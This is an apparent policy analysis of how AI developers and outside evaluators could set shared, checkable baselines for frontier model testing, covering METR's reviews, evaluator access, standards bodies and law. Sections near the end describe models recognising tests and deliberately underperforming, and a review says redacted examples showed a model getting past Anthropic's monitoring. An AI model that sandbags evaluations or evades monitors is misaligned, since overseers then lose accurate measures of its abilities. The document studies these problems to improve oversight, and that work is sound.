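A fixed test lets people compare this year's result with last year's, but companies get better at preparing for it. SPEC has tended to favour stability. Its committee began work on a new processor test in 2020, considered more than 70 candidate programs and chose 38 (SPEC, 2026). The new suites came out in May 2026, nine years after the previous ones. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, Silber-Chaussumier (2026) attributes the long process to hundreds of hours of checking by volunteers, so not all of the delay was the stalling that theorists expect from standards committees.

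MLPerf moves faster. Its first two training rounds were six months apart, and between them the organisers raised the required accuracy on an image test from 74.9% to 75.9%. Its schedule starts 28 weeks before submission and allows at most two new tests per round. This is much closer to the pace AI evaluations need, although developers might release new models while a test is being prepared.

Revising a test can create a new loophole. When Europe introduced its new laboratory test for cars, it planned to set future carbon dioxide limits as a percentage cut from the results on that test. In 2018 the European Commission found that carmakers were declaring figures 4.5% higher on average than their own measurements. If a car really emitted 100 grams per kilometre, a 15% cut would set its limit at 85 grams, but declaring 104.5 would raise that limit to 88.8. The EU responded by calculating the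 cuts from measured emissions instead of declared ones.

If AI developers each promised to limit their progress to a percentage of their current loss or score, they would gain by making that starting point look worse. An outsider should therefore measure it, preferably before anyone knows it will be used as the baseline.

Some parts of a test can change more often than others. The Fed writes a new hypothetical recession for its bank stress test every year but calculates the same capital ratio. AI developers could keep the attacker, the baseline and the pass mark fixed for a set period and replace only the questions. This would work less well if models acquired an ability that the original scenario didn't cover, so developers would need a way to add a scenario before the period ended.

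### Own models or a common one

A common model makes results comparable, but a mistake in it can affect everyone who uses it. In 2013, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke warned that banks might end up with a "model monoculture" if they all copied the Fed's methods. Similarly, if every AI laboratory used the same test, they could all miss a route to a weapon that the test overlooked.

Suppose any one test has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If five laboratories use the same test, there is a 20% chance that all of them miss it. If they use five independent tests on the same model, the chance that all five miss it is only 0.03% (0.2⁵). More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one rises from 5% to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Real tests would share some blind spots, so the benefit of using five would be smaller.

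Developers could combine the two approaches by using a floor like Basel's. Each developer could run both a common test and its own, but couldn't assume a risk much lower than the common test found. For example, if the common test found that a model helped 30% of novices succeed, a 72.5% floor would stop the developer from assuming a figure below about 22%, whatever its own trial found. If its own trial found a figure above that floor, the developer would use that figure unchanged.

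The percentage would be harder to justify than in banking. Banks have decades of records of loan defaults, so supervisors can check whether a model has been too optimistic. No such record exists for AI-enabled catastrophes, so developers would have to negotiate the size of the discount with little evidence of how far their own tests understate the danger.

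## How can a shared baseline be checked without giving away secrets?

Developers can show their evidence to an outside evaluator who publishes only the conclusions, or they can use tests and calculations that keep the sensitive parts hidden. If a developer publishes only a score, its rivals have to trust its account of the tools, computing budget and model version, but publishing everything would let them copy whatever made its model better, which may speed up the race. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company gives evaluators deep access to it and has them share their evidence and conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator as well as the developer.

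### METR's study of Anthropic

METR carried out the most detailed study of this kind between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

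According to the passages that thezvi quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing and training efficiency, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share.

| Question | METR's finding | Can readers check it? |
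|---|---|---|
| How fast are scores on Anthropic's capability index rising? | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | Only partly, because most of the benchmarks are internal |
| How fast is progress overall? | About twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise METR | No, because this also rests on redacted evidence |
| Did faster growth in training compute cause the speed-up? | No, and METR is confident of this | No, because Anthropic keeps its compute figures private |
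| Will something slow progress in the next 12 months? | METR saw no convincing sign of it, but isn't confident | No, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The pace of progress had only doubled, so these self-reports are a poor guide to it.

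Access to unreleased models mattered. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, the pace had not changed. Time mattered too. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it might have published a different conclusion if it had stopped a few weeks earlier.

The estimate of 1.9 is close to the doubling that Anthropic set as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold. But METR warns that Anthropic's progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 25% faster, the estimate would fall to about 1.5.

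### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said the details of what drives the speed-up were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

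The second reason is plausible, since every competitor would value an explanation of how Anthropic doubled its pace. But it could justify hiding almost anything a sceptic would want to see. Readers have to trust that Anthropic's records were complete and that METR interpreted them well. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might reach a different figure. Letting such a team read the unredacted report would test this without telling competitors anything.

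It is also hard to guess which way Anthropic would have wanted to bias the result. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome fast progress, but a high figure also brings the company closer to a threshold that requires more precautions. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, though it accepts free access to their models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

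In a separate review on 20 October, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It thought the argument fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

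METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and those examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. An honest developer could easily mislead readers in this way by accident. The examples that best show how a model gets past a monitor would also most help someone else do it, so developers remove them first.

Two other reviews examined Anthropic's claims about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In November, METR said the public version of the August report understated how much progress was accelerating.

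These reviews suggest an easy way to improve a shared baseline. Whenever a developer redacts evidence, the evaluator could say whether that evidence makes the published figure look too high or too low. Readers would then at least know which way to adjust the figure, and the evaluator would reveal very little about the developer's methods.

### What different kinds of access can confirm

Researchers distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each token. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Access to the company's records and staff is separate from these levels.

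| Access | What it can confirm about a baseline | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's score with the evaluator's own tools and budget | Abilities hidden by refusals, or a different version used inside the company |
| Grey-box | Pretraining loss on new text, if the evaluator can use the base model | Abilities that would appear only after further training |
| White-box | How well the model performs after further training, and whether two tests used identical weights | A stronger model that the company didn't mention |
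| Records and staff | Which models exist, how many tests the company ran and how much computing it used | Anything the company left out of its records |

An evaluator can have deep access to a developer's internal records without deep access to its models, or the reverse. The METR team now working inside Anthropic can see many internal records but not the architecture of the models. Records are more useful than weights for checking a claim about how much research AI does, but less useful for checking whether a model is hiding an ability.

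More access also creates more opportunities for theft, and evaluators are targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company machines, but this lets developers watch what the evaluators do.

Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an auditing institute, that defines four AI Assurance Levels. They range from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A low level may be enough for a figure that a company publishes voluntarily and doesn't have to act on. A pacing agreement would need a much higher level, because a company that secretly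 broke the agreement could gain a lead over everyone who complied.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, leaders of the main American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with independent evaluators but doesn't specify how.

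The companies and evaluators then argued over who would control publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, and Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

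METR's team was working inside Anthropic by 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms with those of two of those four, as described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
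|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

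Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Either company can demand redactions, and METR and Apollo can tell readers about them. Anthropic gives less freedom to newer partners. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's other two partners are METR, which will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which will analyse models' internals. thezvi calls all four partners good choices but argues that their access falls well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read Slack, can talk only to certain staff, and aren't checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Slack access would matter for a shared baseline because Anthropic's figure for AI-led research relied partly on Slack messages, and nobody could check an equivalent figure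 for OpenAI without similar records.

An earlier investigation shows how much outside evaluators depend on what a company gives them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they wrote and redacted their report.

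Staff may also be afraid to help. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes that account. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to mention a test that the company left out.

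Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but it chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it would fail the stricter test in an open letter from evaluators, who say an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

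### Keeping the questions secret

A third party can write the test and keep the questions secret from every developer. MINT Research reports that MLCommons, the group behind MLPerf, runs its AILuminate safety test privately and keeps reserve sets of prompts to replace those it has used.

The evaluator's questions are most exposed during testing. If the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them and train its next model on them. Google DeepMind researchers describe a system that prevents Google from seeing the evaluator's prompts. Even with such a system, a developer that knows what kind of questions to expect can write thousands of similar ones for training.

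Writing enough questions takes the most work. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each model needs 200 questions that nobody has used before. The evaluator would have to write 4,000 a year. If the developers all submitted their models on the same four dates, they could share each set, and 800 would be enough.

### Committing to a result before revealing it

Two developers who exchange scores may both want to go second, so that they can adjust their own score after seeing the other's. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. Each developer writes its score in a file and runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Both publish their codes before either reveals its file. Anyone can then recompute the codes to check that neither file was changed, because it is practically impossible to find a different file that gives the same code.

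The file also needs a long random number. Without one, a rival could work out the score from the code, because a computer could instantly try all 1,001 possible scores between 0.0% and 100.0%.

The same method can identify a model. If a developer publishes a hash of its model's weights, an evaluator with access to the weights can confirm that they are from the same version. This would have prevented the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview. An evaluator can also publish a hash of its questions before testing, to prove that it didn't change them after seeing which models did well.

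Commitments are easy to make, but they can't prove that a score is true. A developer could also run a test ten times, commit to all ten results and reveal only the one it likes. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on one commitment per test and require everyone to reveal every committed file. They could add random audits to discourage false scores. If an auditor checks one result in five, a developer that falsifies three has about a 49% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8³).

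### One evaluator for every developer

If the same team tests every model, differences in tools, grading and effort largely disappear. METR tried a version of this in February and March 2026, in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. So redactions as heavy as those in the later study of Anthropic aren't inevitable, though that study covered more about how a company improves its models.

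A developer could still cheat by supplying a weaker version of its model or by giving the evaluator poor advice on how to use it. Checking the hash of the weights would help with the first problem. For the second, the evaluator could ask for the developer's own best score and investigate if it couldn't match that score.

The arrangement also gives one organisation access to every company's secrets. The companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would prevent anyone from comparing the two companies' evidence directly. Separate teams could still make some comparison possible by following the same written procedure and testing the same reference model.

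### Calculating with figures that nobody reveals

With secure computation, several parties can calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. Suppose three developers spend 20, 30 and 40 units on capabilities research and want to know the average. Each splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others.

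| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 57 | −81 | 44 | 20 |
| B's figure | −12 | 65 | −23 | 30 |
| C's figure | 9 | 38 | −7 | 40 |
| Published total | 54 | 22 | 14 | 90 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only that total. The three totals add up to 90, so the average is 30, and no developer has seen another's figure. But if A and B told each other their figures, they could work out C's by subtraction. With only two developers, each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the combined total.

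OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore do better to calculate a yes-or-no answer, such as whether both are below an agreed limit. If the answer is yes, neither learns how close the other is to the limit. This could also reduce the danger, described earlier, that hostile rivals take more risks when they learn they are nearly level.

Secure computation is practical for small calculations. MINT Research mentions one for a confidential biosecurity benchmark that took just over a minute. Running an entire frontier model this way would take far more computation, because every step the model performs would need the same protection. A developer can also enter a false figure, and the calculation would hide it just as it hides a true one, so someone still has to compare the inputs with the company's records.

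### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that the model performs as well in the test as it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A model might therefore underperform in a test even if its developer is honest.

Suppose a model's true success rate is t, it recognises a share r of the tasks as tests, and its success rate on those falls to u. Its measured score is:

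measured score = (1 − r) × t + r × u

| | True success rate | Rate on tasks it recognises | Share it recognises | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Newer model | 66% | 20% | 80% | 29% |
| A rival's model | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The newer model is the most capable of the three but gets the lowest score. A developer that promised extra safeguards only for models stronger than its last one would release the newer model without them. The rival would appear to be ahead, and might have to slow down under an agreement that let the stronger model continue.

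The error also spreads if everyone uses the older model as the baseline. A new model that succeeded 60% of the time without holding back would seem 1.5 times as capable as the older one (60% against 40%), although the two are equally capable. No fixed correction would solve this, because r and u can differ between models, tests and laboratories.

Developers can check what models write for signs that they are deliberately underperforming on tests. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests on versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The sample is large enough because a model would have to hold back in many transcripts to change its score much. It is harder to notice the holding back in any of them. Anthropic thinks a model that held back would probably mention it in its reasoning at least once, but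 thezvi doubts that this will remain true of more capable models.

An evaluator with white-box access can run a stronger check by training the model briefly on similar tasks, rewarding success, and testing it again. If the older model's score jumped from 40% to 60% after very little training, the model probably had the ability already. The evaluator would also have to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability, to see how much the training itself teaches. This check requires the kind of access developers are most reluctant to give, and in biology or hacking it may also mean training a model to be more dangerous.

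## Who should set and revise the shared assumptions?

Governments should probably decide which developers must be tested and what happens after a bad result, and leave the baselines to an independent technical body. Both would need evidence from the developers, who know the models best but also have the most to gain from a baseline that favors them. In late 2026 the developers were nonetheless planning their own standards body, with no government oversight.

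### The developers' plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. The body would choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as "Frontier-class" and design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money.

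Developers have a good case for setting and revising the assumptions themselves. They know how to get the best performance from their models, they can pay for large-scale testing, and they don't have to wait for Congress. Within a day of Hassabis's essay, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the idea, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then formed a working group. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had begun before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. According to more of that outlet's reporting, relayed in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the White House had drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly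 opposed it. Officials told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

The companies have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, determine how to carry out the laboratories' voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether it should also run tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs some.

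The authority doesn't appear to have launched. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported a target launch date of the end of the year or early 2027. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) still listed a FINRA-style body among the ideas people had suggested.

The plan also lacks much of what makes FINRA work. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes to its rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the new authority's enforcement powers. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a baseline can leave. The companies could reply, as Hassabis does, that the voluntary standard is a first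 step toward a compulsory one. That reply would be stronger if they agreed now on when the rules should become law.

### What the White House Accord requires

The "White House Accords" that OpenAI's Sam Altman cites are presumably the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

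- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and making sure that someone fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. But the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. Three developers could therefore use the three different comparison groups from the hypothetical novice trial without breaking the accord.

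The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room to turn its promises into law later.

### The cartel charge

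On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports his view that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

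Shared rules can favour large companies. If testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Hassabis proposes exempting any model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. This addresses the cost but doesn't give developers a part in setting the rules. The working group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later, after their competitors have chosen the baseline.

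Critics outside the industry have other objections. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, opposes letting companies define safety on their own terms. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that rules for a few frontier laboratories would not address older problems, such as the market power of the technology companies that supply data and computing. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

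### What competition law lets rivals agree on

American courts usually judge a shared technical standard under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. They are much quicker to condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output. European law draws a similar line. Courts would likely treat AI agreements the same way, though the details of each would matter.

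| Agreement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Use the same baseline, questions and grading | Usually lawful if the process is open and fair |
| Tell one another about launch dates and computing plans | Risky, because rivals could use the information to coordinate |
| Hold back any model that fails a shared test | Uncertain, and easier to defend if an outsider runs the test |
| Cap everyone's computing, or pause together | Riskiest, because it resembles a limit on output |

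A 2021 European case shows the difference between sharing a technical standard and agreeing to hold back technology. The European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. But the Commission did not object to the companies standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid or discussing the fluid's quality.

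A limit that competing developers agree on may break antitrust law even if they intend it to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. A laboratory that joined a voluntary pause could expect its opponents to cite that case.

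Rivals can also abuse standard-setting. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court held that the largest steel conduit maker could be liable under competition law. Courts already take complaints like Gomez's seriously, but Gomez would need evidence of this kind of manipulation.

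Government supervision can shield agreements among competitors from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange's members fix their commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A private AI authority would have no such protection. This matters most for Hassabis's suggestion that the body might coordinate a slowdown. The developers could avoid the problem by making separate promises, asking the Justice Department for its view of the plan in advance, or persuading Congress to require the slowdown.

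### An independent technical body

An independent body could choose a baseline without caring which developer it favours. Governments used outside models of seabed mining and acid rain partly for that reason, and they could question how the models worked. Hassabis's design would provide some of this independence. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests instead of relying on the laboratories.

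Two government institutes, CAISI in the US and the UK AI Security Institute, already do some of the work. Trump signed an order on 2 June that created a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute published technical guidance in October on gaps in frontier model evaluation (Daws, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, 2026). Some members of the developers' working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with the testing frontier models need.

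OpenAI also supports the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into open specifications. Third parties would use the specifications to check whether companies conform, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Such specifications could define how to record a token budget or a comparison group, but somebody would still have to choose the budget and the group.

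The new authority would have difficulty staying independent. The people who understand these tests have often worked with the laboratories. Paul Christiano, one candidate for its scientific adviser, advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Funding creates another tie, because if three developers each paid a third of the budget, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share.

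American accounting shows how much pressure an independent body can face. In the early 1990s the board that writes accounting standards proposed making companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered their reported profits. Companies objected, the Senate passed a resolution against the idea by 88 votes to 9, and the board settled for a weaker rule. It imposed the stronger one in 2004, two years after Congress replaced the voluntary contributions it relied on with a compulsory fee on public companies. The fee may not be the reason, since accounting scandals had also changed the politics by then. But a compulsory fee would at least stop an AI developer from withholding money from the body over an unwelcome baseline.

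### What governments ask for now

Only a government can make an unwilling developer hand over its model, and a government can also order a slowdown without creating a cartel. But lawmakers have so far mostly left the choice of assumptions to the companies. The table compares California's SB 53 with the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

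| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company defines levels of risk by what a model can do | The company defines and publishes its own |
| Baseline | None required, but a company may compare a model with a "safe reference model" | None required, but the law disregards information already public from a source other than an AI model |
| Methods | State-of-the-art tests, with elicitation that matches what attackers could realistically do | The company describes its own |
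| Outside testers | Required, with exceptions | The company reports how far it used them |
| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year, with reasons for any material change |

California's exception resembles a comparison with novices who have the internet but no AI, since it disregards information that a model only repeats from ordinary public sources such as websites and textbooks. The European rule resembles a comparison with an earlier model. It partly protects against the problem of small steps, because the new model can't score noticeably higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks.

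New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's approach more closely. It also lets each company set its own baseline. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. The bill the legislature originally passed required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. Such a rule would do more to help readers compare companies than another description of each company's methods.

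Legal language influences what companies write. One developer's framework, reproduced by METR (2025), uses terms close to those of the European code. It commits the developer to state-of-the-art elicitation and valid, reproducible tests, and it specifies when during development testing must happen. Two companies could make these same commitments and still assume different attackers in their tests.

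A company can also keep one set of assumptions for the law and another for its own decisions. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. There may be good legal reasons for this, but a regulator that wants a shared baseline should ask which document the company uses to decide whether to release a model.

The main objection to putting governments in charge is that they can be slow or erratic. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart see this as a reason to create an expert agency with clear legal powers. A statute could set the procedure and allow appeals to a court, while the agency updated the technical details. The agency would still be slower than a private body,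 but developers would know in advance what could stop a release.

### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Developers would assess risk when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
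- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training, use or release of one that posed unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of an employee.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, and the agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

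The last two would need a shared measure of ability, such as a capability index. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models and can judge for itself when the wait applies, but a law covering every developer couldn't leave that judgement to each company. thezvi supports audited risk reports but asks who would audit them and who would decide what they must contain, since a company that wanted to game such a report could probably do so.

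Amodei and OpenAI disagree about whether states should be able to add to federal AI rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. OpenAI's June blueprint would write the main state laws into federal law and stop states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single federal baseline would make results easier to compare, but only the federal government could correct a bad one. One compromise would be to require the same core test everywhere and let states demand additional tests.

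Democrats take control of Congress in January and could pass a bill, though the White House may not welcome it, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Australia announced on 10 November that it would require independent evaluation and make companies respond to updated standards, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it hasn't yet specified thresholds or a starting date.

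### Chinese and open-weight developers

Hassabis wants the tests to cover every frontier model, including foreign models and those with published weights. Access to the American market would give foreign companies a reason to comply, but it would have little effect on a laboratory that published its weights abroad, because anyone could download them. TechCentral notes that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, so the company may reject the purpose of the tests as well as the American body's authority.

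Robert Trager, a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, suggests working through governments instead. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Trager (2026) uses the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, as a model. It checks whether countries have adequate laws and regulators, rather than inspecting banks itself, and lists the countries that fail. Banks then avoid those countries. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. An AI equivalent would ask its members to trade chips, cloud computing and advanced models only with countries that met the standard. Trager thinks China and the United States would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

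This could spread a common rule quickly, but it would be weak at checking baselines. Anyone can read a country's laws to see whether they require a novice trial, but only someone with access to a laboratory can find out whether it gave its model enough tokens in that trial. Members could partly make up for this by having their national institutes test the same reference model.

American rules that left China out might still be worth having. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work, though these are one analyst's estimates of something hard to observe. If American companies held new models back for longer, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait longer to learn from them. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory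 coalition of willing countries, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Even if an outside body has no authority over open-weight developers, it can download their models and test them itself. It should do so promptly, because a strong public model changes what attackers already have and may let other companies argue that their own releases add little risk. Open-weight developers have a fair complaint about the scoring. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so testers would have to score it without safeguards, while a rival's closed model might pass with its safeguards on. This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but open-weight developers should be able to contest the rule before it takes effect.

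### Who may change a baseline, and how often

Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter but gives no voting rule. That pace suits the test questions, but the baseline should stay fixed for longer, as the capital ratio does in the Fed's stress tests. Reviewing the baseline yearly would match the European and Californian cycles. The body would also need a way to act faster in an emergency, as the Financial Action Task Force did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

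The voting rule matters as much as the timetable. Suppose three developers each independently have a 60% chance of supporting a sensible change. The change passes 22% of the time (0.6³) if the vote must be unanimous, and 65% of the time if two votes are enough. Requiring unanimity would stop a developer from weakening a test it was about to fail, but would also let it keep an outdated test that its models could pass.

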